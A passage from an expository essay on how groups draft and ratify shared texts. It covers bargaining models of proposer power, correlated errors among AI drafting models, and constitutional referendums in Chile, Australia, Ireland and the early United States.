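| 4 | 0.46 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0% |

A single draw gives everyone the same chance of being the drafter, but the winner still has the drafter's full power. If the participant at 8 wins, the group gets 8, although five of the seven would prefer 5. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, the first proposer is also drawn at random and still keeps more than half the money under majority rule. Luck may even out for a group that issues a statement every month, but not for a panel that meets once.

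Drawing again after a failed vote does reduce the winner's power. Suppose a rejected text leads to a second draw from all seven participants, and only a second rejection leaves the group at 1. The participant at 5 expects the second text to be 1.71 points away on average, so they reject any first text further away than that. Drafters at 7 and 8 must therefore propose 6.71, and those at 2 and 3 must propose 3.29. The first text's average distance from 5 falls from 1.71 to 1.27.

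### When everyone knows who drafts next

When a group is dividing something, taking turns can give the first drafter much more power than a lottery would, even though it may look fairer. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019) prove in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* that the first proposer can take everything if members know enough about who will propose next.

Suppose seven people divide a sum by majority vote and have two rounds to agree. In the second round, the drafter can take all the money, because a rejection would leave everyone with nothing. If everyone knows from the start who the second drafter will be, the five people who draft in neither round can expect nothing from the second. The first drafter needs only three of their votes and can win them by offering each person almost nothing.

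The result also holds without a last round. Let *λ* be the smallest share that any drafter keeps, and *δ* the fraction of the money's value that remains after a failed vote. The next drafter will keep at least *λ*, so the others can expect at most 1 − *λ* between them. The current drafter can buy enough of their votes for *δ*(1 − *λ*) or less. Since this is true of every drafter,

*λ* ≥ 1 − *δ*(1 − *λ*), which means 1 − *λ* ≤ *δ*(1 − *λ*).

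When *δ* is below 1, this is possible only if *λ* = 1. As in the Baron–Ferejohn model, the proof assumes that people's behaviour doesn't depend on past offers or votes.

It is enough for members to be able to rule out some people as the next drafter, as long as they can rule out at least as many as the votes a proposal needs, which is four in a group of seven. A fixed rotation or a published calendar rules out six. Naming the next chair in advance can also be enough, if everyone knows that this chair only picks drafters from three allies, which rules out the other four members. Under unanimity the effect disappears, because the current drafter also needs the next drafter's vote.

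Ali and colleagues suggest making the order less predictable, either by randomizing it or by making the selection less transparent. They acknowledge the common view that opaque procedures invite corruption. A convener can avoid that problem by holding a public draw only after a text has failed, so that everyone can check the draw but nobody can plan for its result in advance.

This danger is smaller when positions lie on one line. In the example with two draws, suppose the convener names the second drafter before the first vote. The first text can then be no further from 5 than the second drafter's ideal is. A first drafter at 2 can pass 2 if the second drafter is at 8, but only 5 if the second drafter is at 5. Across all possible draws, the average distance from 5 is 1.14, slightly less than the 1.27 without an announcement. Predictable turns are therefore a problem mainly for statements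 whose demands compete for money or space.

Even when groups are dividing money, the effect has been hard to find in the laboratory. Agranov and colleagues tested it in three-round games at Irvine. Some groups knew nothing about who would propose next, some could rule out one person, and some knew exactly who it would be. The first proposer's average share should have risen from 67% to about 79% and then to 100% as groups knew more, but it stayed between 41% and 44%.

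When the Irvine students knew who the next proposer would be, they picked the weak partner barely more often than chance. They did worse when they could rule out only one person as the next proposer. That person's vote was the cheapest in theory, but only 31% of the offers that bought a single vote went to them. Caltech students, who played only the version with a named next proposer, picked the weak partner 75% of the time, but 62% of their offers to weak partners were roughly equal splits.

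An earlier draft, *Identifying and Exploiting Weak Coalition Partners in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2019), also reports small trials with no fixed number of rounds, in which people could send messages. In groups of three, announcing the next proposer changed the current proposer's average share from 49% to 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. In groups of five, the share fell from 52% to 26%, the opposite of what theory predicts. In their messages, the student participants never discussed who would propose next. A professional negotiator, or software built to search for votes that can be won with a small share, might well use the announcement.

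### One turn each

Another way to share the power is to bar people from drafting twice. Kim (2022), in *One Bite at the Apple*, studied this rule in a model where each new proposer is drawn at random from those who haven't yet had a turn.

Barring the first proposer from the next draw makes the other members more likely to win it, so their votes cost more. With *n* members, the price of a vote rises from *δ*/*n* to *δ*/(*n* − 1). If a proposal needs two of three votes and each failure costs 20% of the money, the share needed to win a partner's vote rises from 27% to 40%, and the proposer's share falls from 73% to 60%. Under unanimity, the proposer has to pay each of the others 40% and keeps only 20%.

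The rule has a weakness if several proposals fail. Former proposers can't draft again, so they have less and less to gain from holding out. By the fourth round in a group of seven, three members are former proposers. Their votes and the new proposer's make a majority, so the new proposer can take everything.

Kim tested the rule with students at Irvine. Under majority rule, proposers who bought just enough votes were predicted to keep 60% whatever the size of the group. In the last five of 15 games, they kept about 51% in groups of three and 31% in groups of seven. Under unanimity in groups of three, proposers kept about 35% instead of the predicted 20%, so their predicted disadvantage did not appear. No groups played under the ordinary rule, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference the bar made.

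It did show that a failed proposal can hurt the person who made it. In theory, former proposers should accept the smallest offers in the next round, but other members tended to leave them out. In a further session, the computer randomly barred one member from proposing, and the others were more likely to include that person than a former proposer. The difference looks like retaliation. The next drafter may therefore be less willing to accommodate a participant who drafted an unpopular text, which could discourage people from taking a turn.

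### Letting anyone propose at any time

A convener could also do without turns. Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, had groups of three in Vienna divide €30 on a shared screen. Anyone could click on a proposed division or change their mind at any time. The game ended once enough people had stayed on the same division for five seconds, and the money shrank by 10% every ten seconds.

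When only two of the three people had to agree, the usual proposer's advantage disappeared. Half of all games ended with two people splitting the money equally and the third getting nothing. In 23% of games, the person who first clicked on the winning division got less than one of the others, while in about 12% they got more than either of the others. In an earlier experiment with a randomly drawn proposer, the most common result was a 60–40 split in the proposer's favour.

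Tremewan and Vanberg suggest that people were competing for a place in the majority. If two people have settled on an equal split, the third can break it up only by offering one of them more than half. Still, the first person to click on anything earned 36% of the original sum on average, compared with 30% for the others.

Open proposing removed the proposer's advantage but didn't protect the person left out. Under unanimity, 90% of games ended in an equal three-way split, but groups lost 15% of the money to delay, compared with 4% under majority rule.

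A shared document where anyone can post a complete alternative would be the closest equivalent for a statement. If positions lie on one line, a text at 5 should survive once somebody posts it. If the statement has room for only a few demands, two-thirds of the group could still fill it with their own.

### Whether AI drafters differ from one another

AI systems make it easy to get several drafts, but three AI drafters improve on one only if they make different mistakes. Language models often make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when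 they came from different companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, while the typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* drafters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

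*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

Choosing models from different companies may help a little. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found a correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between families when small models estimated unknown quantities.

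Comparing models two at a time can also miss a weakness they all share. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs predicted. Chen concludes that combining models helps when they fail on different questions, and that simply adding more models does little.

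A convener also shouldn't let the models vote on which draft is best. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Similarly, a good draft may be among the candidates even if most of the models prefer another, so there is reason to show participants all the drafts.

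Group statements have no single correct answer, so similarity in open-ended writing is more relevant. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models in 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, where 1 means identical. Switching models therefore adds more variety than asking one model again, but answers from most pairs of models were still more alike than answers from pairs of people.

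Some of that similarity comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, against a 2025 paper that argued models were converging on the same ideas. They acknowledge that answers can be repetitive. When they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse.

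None of this measures whether models lean the same way when they draft a group's position. The closest evidence is from Tsirtsis and colleagues, who found that most of the nine models they studied pushed social media posts in similar directions. The running example suggests that a shared lean matters much less if each drafter starts from a different person's view. The table gives the average distance from 5 when the models draft accurately and when every text comes out 2 points higher than intended.

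| Drafts | Accurate models | Every text 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| Three, all aimed at the median | 0 | 2 |
| One, for a participant drawn by lot | 1.71 | 2.14 |
| Three, for three participants drawn by lot | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When all three models aim at the median, all three texts land on 7, so participants have no real choice. The texts are spread out if the models write for different participants instead. The lean moves texts for people above the median further from 5, but moves texts for people at 2 and 3 closer to it. Three imperfect drafters with different starting points therefore do almost as well as three accurate ones, provided participants can tell each text's position.

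Using different models also does little good if they all get the same slanted instructions. If a convener writes one prompt for three models, their drafts will differ mainly in style. It would be safer to let separate operators, such as groups on opposite sides of the question, each instruct their own model.

### Who appoints the drafters and merges their texts

Somebody still decides who can be a drafter. A convener who wants 10 could appoint three outsiders who want 8, 9 and 10, and the group would get 8. Asking for volunteers is less obviously biased but can have a similar effect. If only the participants who want 6, 7 and 8 volunteer, the group gets 6. Drawing names at random from the whole group avoids this, as long as the draw is public and the convener can't repeat it until it produces the names they want.

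People picked in the draw may also decline. If the convener lets them pass the task to anyone they like, the most determined participants could end up writing most of the drafts. Drawing a replacement from the remaining participants is better, though it doesn't help much if most of the moderates are too busy to write.

Merging is the other point of control. As with merged amendments, whoever combines the drafts regains a single drafter's power if the group votes only on the combined text. The ballot should therefore include the original drafts alongside any merged version.

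Keeping each draft whole also makes the statement more coherent. One draft might propose a two-year trial of votes at 16 in local elections, and another might give 16-year-olds the vote everywhere and review the change after five years. Either plan could work, but a text with a paragraph from each could commit the council to both. Rotation has a similar problem if each new drafter edits the last one's text, because later drafters may leave in sentences that no longer fit.

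Several drafts also take longer to read than one. If each draft takes ten minutes, seven people spend a total of 70 minutes reading one draft and 210 minutes reading three. A resident who has never written a policy statement may need days to produce a draft. AI help would shorten the writing time, but if all three residents use the same assistant, it could push their drafts in the same direction.

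## Public votes on constitutions and referendum texts drafted by others

Unlike a panel of seven, an electorate of millions can't share the drafting, so a convention, parliament or government writes the text and citizens vote yes or no. Constitutional referendums are therefore the largest record of ratification votes on texts that other people wrote.

### How often voters accept

Elkins and Hudson, in *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, collected the results of national votes up to 2016:

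| | Passed | Rejected | Share passed | Average "yes" vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New constitutions | 168 | 11 | 94% | 84% |
| Amendments | 277 | 174 | 61% | 73% |

Drafters could have a 94% pass rate even if they asked for as much as they could get, so the rate doesn't show that they usually write what people want. They would lose only when they misjudged what voters would accept. In the seven-person example, with the fallback at 1, a drafter who wants 5 wins every vote, and so does one who wants 10 and proposes 9.

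A wide margin, such as the average "yes" vote of 84%, suggests good drafting, as it does with school budgets, but a terrible fallback can also produce a large majority for an extreme text. Suppose the alternative to a new constitution is civil war, and each of the seven participants thinks war is as bad as a text 8 points from their ideal. All seven will then accept a text at 10. Many African countries voted on their first constitutions as they gained independence, when few people wanted the alternative. Some other lopsided results come from governments that may not have counted the votes honestly.

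Leaders can also avoid votes they expect to lose. Elkins and Hudson found 68 new constitutions that replaced ones requiring a referendum for amendments, and only half of the 68 went to a referendum. The choice of proposals also affects approval rates. Australians have approved 75% of proposed changes to their state constitutions but only 18% of those to the federal one. Kildea (2025), in *Getting to Yes*, attributes the gap partly to states carefully choosing uncontentious reforms and building agreement first.

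Elkins and Hudson tentatively suggest several reasons why whole constitutions pass more often than amendments. Less democratic governments propose more whole constitutions. Voters may also have a clear view of one amendment but none of a document of 10,000 to 20,000 words, and people without a view tend to vote yes. Voters also cannot reject one part of a large package, as with the riders discussed earlier. These explanations are hard to separate.

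The 11 rejected constitutions include five that leaders were more or less obliged to put to a vote, and four where a powerful leader or regime apparently misjudged the public. Uruguay's military government lost in 1980 but introduced some of its changes anyway, so rejection only partly kept the existing rules in place. In France, rejection worked as it is supposed to. Voters rejected a constitution drafted by two left-wing parties, with a single-chamber parliament, in May 1946, and accepted a revised text with two chambers in October.

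Two votes in 2025 fit the older pattern. In September, Guinea approved a constitution written under a military government, with 89% in favor according to official results. The constitution allowed the country's military leader to run for president. In November, about 62% of voters in Ecuador rejected calling an assembly to write a new constitution, seven months after re-electing the president who proposed it. They could turn down a drafting body before it wrote anything, which participants in a consultation can rarely do.

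### Five texts that failed

The table compares recent rejections in three democracies.

| Vote | Who drafted the text | If voters rejected it | Required majority | Voted "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 2022 | Convention with a left-wing majority | Existing constitution | National | 38% |
| Chile, 2023 | Council with a right-wing majority | Existing constitution | National | 44% |
| Australia, 1999 | Convention chose the model, government wrote the question | Monarchy | National, and in four of six states | 45% |
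| Ireland, 2024 (family) | Government, after a citizens' assembly | Existing wording | National | 32% |
| Ireland, 2024 (care) | Government, after a citizens' assembly | Existing wording | National | 26% |

In each case, voters could keep the constitution they already had. The required majority didn't decide any of these results, since every text also got less than half the national vote.

### Chile's two drafts

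In 2020, after a wave of protests, 78% of Chilean voters chose to replace the constitution from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez report in *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda* that left-wing parties and independents then won the two-thirds of convention seats needed to approve a text, leaving the right with too few to block anything. The draft defined Chile as a state of several nations, abolished the Senate, and added a right to abortion and new social rights. Voters rejected it in September 2022.

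A second body then wrote another draft, which voters also rejected. According to International IDEA's *Chileans reject draft constitution in second referendum* (2023), right-wing and far-right members had the majority this time, and critics thought the text threatened women's rights.

In *Cases of Failed Amendments*, Tsebelis (2025) notes that both drafts may have been further from the median voter than the existing constitution, which Chile had amended many times. The seven-person example shows how this could happen. If the fallback is 4, a draft at 2 gets two votes and a draft at 8 gets three, so the group stays at 4 even though four of the seven would prefer 5.

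The two drafting bodies wanted opposite things, as rival drafters should, but their texts never appeared on the same ballot, so neither body had to write a text that voters preferred to the other's. The two-thirds rule didn't help in the first convention, because a high threshold inside a drafting body protects only the people that body represents.

The final vote protected the public. Verdugo (2023), in *Referéndum y procesos constituyentes*, argues that the best justification for holding such a vote is that it acts as a counterweight to the convention.

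It is less clear that Chileans were judging the text. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez tested this during the 2022 campaign by showing people pairs of imaginary constitutions that differed at random on four disputed subjects: whether Chile was one nation or several, the structure of parliament, pensions, and the environment. People who planned to vote "yes" favoured several of the draft's provisions. Those who planned to vote "no" were mostly indifferent between the draft's provisions and the existing ones, though they preferred a single nation. Respondents overall preferred the draft's public pensions to the existing system.

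Support for the government predicted the vote much better than ideology did. But people may have supported the government for the same reasons that they liked the draft, so this doesn't show that the president's unpopularity caused the defeat. The experiment also reduced a very long text to four subjects. In a poll that Tsebelis reports, 40% of "no" voters mentioned a bad or untrustworthy process, 39% mentioned disapproval of the president's government, and 35% mentioned the provisions on several nations and indigenous autonomy. After the second vote, 55% of "no" voters said they disliked the proposal, and many cited setbacks on abortion and for women, so the text probably mattered more that time.

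Another explanation is that people compared the 2022 draft with a better one they hoped to get later. GIGA (2022) reports that most of those who rejected it still wanted a new constitution. Most parties on the "no" side had promised not to block another attempt. World Politics Review's *Chile’s Constitutional Reform Effort Isn’t Over* notes that no law provided for another attempt, but that a growing belief that there would be one was a critical reason for the defeat.

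These voters in effect treated the draft they hoped for as the fallback, but they misjudged it. Chileans got a second draft from the opposite political side and then kept the old constitution. Oregon's voters had made the reverse mistake with school budgets and thought the fallback was worse than it was. Tsebelis treats voters' hopes for a better draft and the extremity of the texts as competing explanations, either of which could account for the result.

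### Australia's one model of a republic

In 1999, Australians voted on replacing the British monarch with a president chosen by two-thirds of parliament. Higley and McAllister (2002), in *Elite division and voter confusion*, report what voters would have chosen if they had had three options:

| First choice | All voters | "Yes" voters | "No" voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republic with an elected president | 55% | 60% | 49% |
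| Republic with a president chosen by parliament | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Monarchy | 24% | 1% | 48% |

About three-quarters wanted a republic, but 54.9% voted against the one proposed. Almost half of the "no" voters wanted a directly elected president. Some may have preferred the monarchy to a president chosen by parliament, while others may have hoped for another vote.

A constitutional convention picked the model for an Australian republic in 1998, by 73 votes to 57 with 22 abstentions. Prime Minister John Howard opposed a republic but had promised a vote, and his government controlled the wording of the question. The first version didn't mention that the president would replace the Queen. Opposition in the cabinet and the need for votes in the Senate forced a change.

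A drafter who prefers the fallback but has to hold a vote wants to propose a text that will fail. With the fallback at 1, they could propose 10, which gets only three votes. Howard's position was similar, but the convention had chosen the model, and the main republican organisation had campaigned for it. The main problem was that voters could consider only one model. They could have chosen first between the two kinds of president, then between the winner and the monarchy. An elected president would have been the favourite, though the campaign could have changed people's minds.

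### Ireland's change of wording

Ireland's constitution describes a woman's "life within the home" as a support to the state. In 2021, a citizens' assembly recommended replacing this with a duty on the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care at home and in the wider community. The government put a weaker text to voters in March 2024, under which the state would "strive to support" only care by family members for one another. A separate amendment would have extended the constitution's idea of the family to "durable relationships" outside marriage. The assembly had also wanted to protect families not based on marriage, but hadn't proposed that phrase.

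Almost 74% voted against the care amendment and almost 68% against the family amendment, on a turnout of 44%. Most of the large parties had supported both amendments. Some opponents thought "strive" was too weak a commitment to carers, some wanted to keep the old wording, and others found "durable relationships" too vague. Much as in Australia, the "no" voters included both people who wanted a stronger text and people who wanted no change.

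The 2024 votes show that a government can't count on an assembly's authority once it has rewritten the assembly's text. They don't show that the assembly's own wording would have passed. In 2018, about 66% of voters approved a constitutional change on abortion that broadly followed an earlier assembly's recommendation, but the subject and the campaign were very different. The simplest safeguard in 2024 would have been to ask the assembly's members whether they supported the government's wording and to publish their answer.

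### Accepting a text while asking for amendments

The ratification of the US Constitution in 1787 and 1788 falls between a closed rule and an open one. Once nine of the 13 states had ratified the framers' text, it would take effect in the states that had accepted it. State conventions could debate the text but couldn't change it for everyone. Opponents wanted amendments before ratification, especially a bill of rights.

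In February 1788, the Massachusetts convention reached a compromise: it ratified the US Constitution by 187 votes to 168 and recommended amendments for the new Congress to consider. Four of the next five states to ratify also recommended amendments. Congress proposed 12 amendments in 1789, and the states had ratified ten of them, the Bill of Rights, by the end of 1791.

A recommendation can win over people who would reject the text as it stands, but this can also help the drafter. In the seven-person example, the participant at 5 rejects a text at 10, which is 5 points away, because the fallback is only 4 points away. Suppose the participant thinks there is a chance *p* that somebody will later amend the text to 8. The expected distance is then

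5(1 − *p*) + 3*p* = 5 − 2*p*,

so the participant accepts if *p* is at least one-half. The drafter can now pass 10 instead of 9. If the later amendment happens exactly half the time, the average result is 9, the same as with no promise. If it never happens, the participants are worse off for having believed it.

Congress partly kept the American promise of amendments. James Madison, who led the work, concentrated on individual rights, and Congress left out most of the states' proposals to weaken the federal government, such as limits on its power to tax. The people who had asked for amendments didn't control which ones they got, but New York and Virginia had given Congress a reason to offer some by calling for a second national convention.

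The fallback also changed as states voted. Ten states had accepted the text by the time New York did, by 30 votes to 27, so rejecting it would have left New York outside the new union instead of preserving the old confederation. Rhode Island's voters rejected the text by more than ten to one in March 1788, in a vote that many supporters boycotted. A state convention accepted it by 34 votes to 32 in 1790, after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with the state. A convener who asks groups to approve a text one after another can put similar pressure on the last ones.

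A panel that accepts a text but recommends amendments could make its approval expire on a fixed date unless the convener has put those amendments to a vote. A convener who broke a promise to hold that vote would then lose the panel's approval.

### Voters who haven't read the text

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that voters know what they are voting on. Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, studied what happens when voters know the fallback but can't see the proposal. Since the exact wording then has no effect on anyone's vote, the drafter has no reason to compromise and proposes the text they most prefer.

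Suppose the seven participants don't read the text and think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The participant at 5 expects it to be 2.5 points away on average, closer than the fallback, which is 4 points away. The participant at 4 expects it to be 2.6 points away on average, and the fallback is 3 points away. Both vote "yes", as do the three with higher ideals, so a text at 10 passes by five votes to two. If everyone had read it, it would have failed by four votes to three.

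Lupia considers three kinds of information that could help:

- **What the drafter wants.** If participants know that the drafter wants 10, they can work out that the text is at 10 and reject it. The drafter then ends up with 1, although participants would have accepted a text at 9 if they had read it. A drafter with known views therefore has a reason to make the text easy to read.
- **Endorsements.** A trusted person or organisation can tell voters in which direction the text would move things. This is enough for people who want to move the other way. It doesn't help the seven participants, who all want something above 1 and need to know how far above it the text is.
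- **What the drafter spent.** If it is expensive to get a text onto the ballot, voters can infer that it makes a large change, because a small one wouldn't be worth the money. Suppose the cost is as bad for the drafter as losing 5 points. Participants then know the text is somewhere from 6 to 10. The participant at 4 now votes "no", but the text still passes by four votes to three. The participant at 5 would vote "no" only if the cost were above 7 points.

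In Lupia's laboratory elections, the option that a fully informed majority would have preferred won 55% of the time when voters were uninformed, 86% when they could see that the proposer had paid to hold the vote, and 92.5% when they were fully informed. Lupia also surveyed Californians leaving the polls in 1988 after voting on several insurance reforms. People who knew which groups supported each reform, but not the details, voted much like similar people who knew the details.

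Australia's referendum on becoming a republic is a counterexample. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling® on the Referendum to make Australia a Republic* (2022) describes a weekend, two weeks before the vote, when 347 people discussed the proposal and questioned experts. Across five factual questions about the proposal and the existing system, the average share of participants who answered correctly rose from 39% to 70%. Support for the proposal rose from 57% to 73%, while the share whose first choice was an elected president fell from 51.5% to 20.5%. The organisers conclude that simple cues hadn't been enough for the public to vote as it would have with more knowledge.

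That may be right, but the weekend changed the kind of republic people wanted as well as their understanding of the proposal. Other experts or briefing materials might have produced a different result, as the organisers partly concede. Lupia's model also assumes that endorsers are completely reliable, but Australian voters heard conflicting advice from leaders of the same party.

The evidence also conflicts on how people vote when they know little about a proposal. Elkins and Hudson expect them to vote "yes", but Higley and McAllister found that a disproportionate share of Australia's "no" voters would have stayed at home if voting hadn't been compulsory. They think voters confused by a complex issue often choose caution. An active "no" campaign may explain the difference. Good Authority reports an experiment with 1,204 Chileans shortly before the 2022 vote. Describing the draft as extreme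 and divisive increased opposition to it, while describing it as reasonable and consensual didn't increase support.

### What changes in a small group

Seven people can read a one-page statement before they vote, so they depend less on endorsements than an electorate does. A participant in a large online consultation may still skim it, and can't learn much from what the drafter spent, because an AI system can write an ambitious text as cheaply as a modest one. Publishing the instructions given to the drafter would be more useful, since reading them is the closest equivalent to knowing a human drafter's aims.

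A small group also rarely hears a campaign against the text. Australia funded official "yes" and "no" committees equally, but participants in a consultation often hear only from the drafter or the convener. A convener could ask a sceptical participant, or a separate AI system, to write a page on the text's errors and omissions. The drafter should be able to reply, because the Chilean experiment suggests that criticism can be more persuasive than praise.

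Without parties to guide them, participants may judge a text by who wrote it. They might reject a fair statement because they distrust AI, or accept a slanted one because they trust it too much. Hiding the drafter's identity would prevent both errors, but it would also hide a useful warning. It might be better to let participants read the text and mark their objections before learning who or what wrote it, and then vote once they know.

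Turnout can change who judges the text. About half of Chile's electorate voted in the 2020 referendum on whether to draft a new constitution, when voting was voluntary. Voting on the draft in 2022 was compulsory and turnout was 86%, so many of the people who judged the draft had not helped decide whether to have one. Online consultations often have the opposite problem. Many people submit opinions but few return for the final vote, so the drafter needs to satisfy only those who return.

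National referendums and small-group votes probably differ most in what happens if the text is rejected. Voters in Chile, Australia and Ireland could reject a text and keep arrangements they had lived with for years. Participants in a small group may know the alternative only from the convener's promise or warning. The rejections in those countries are therefore weak evidence that such a group would reject a slanted text.
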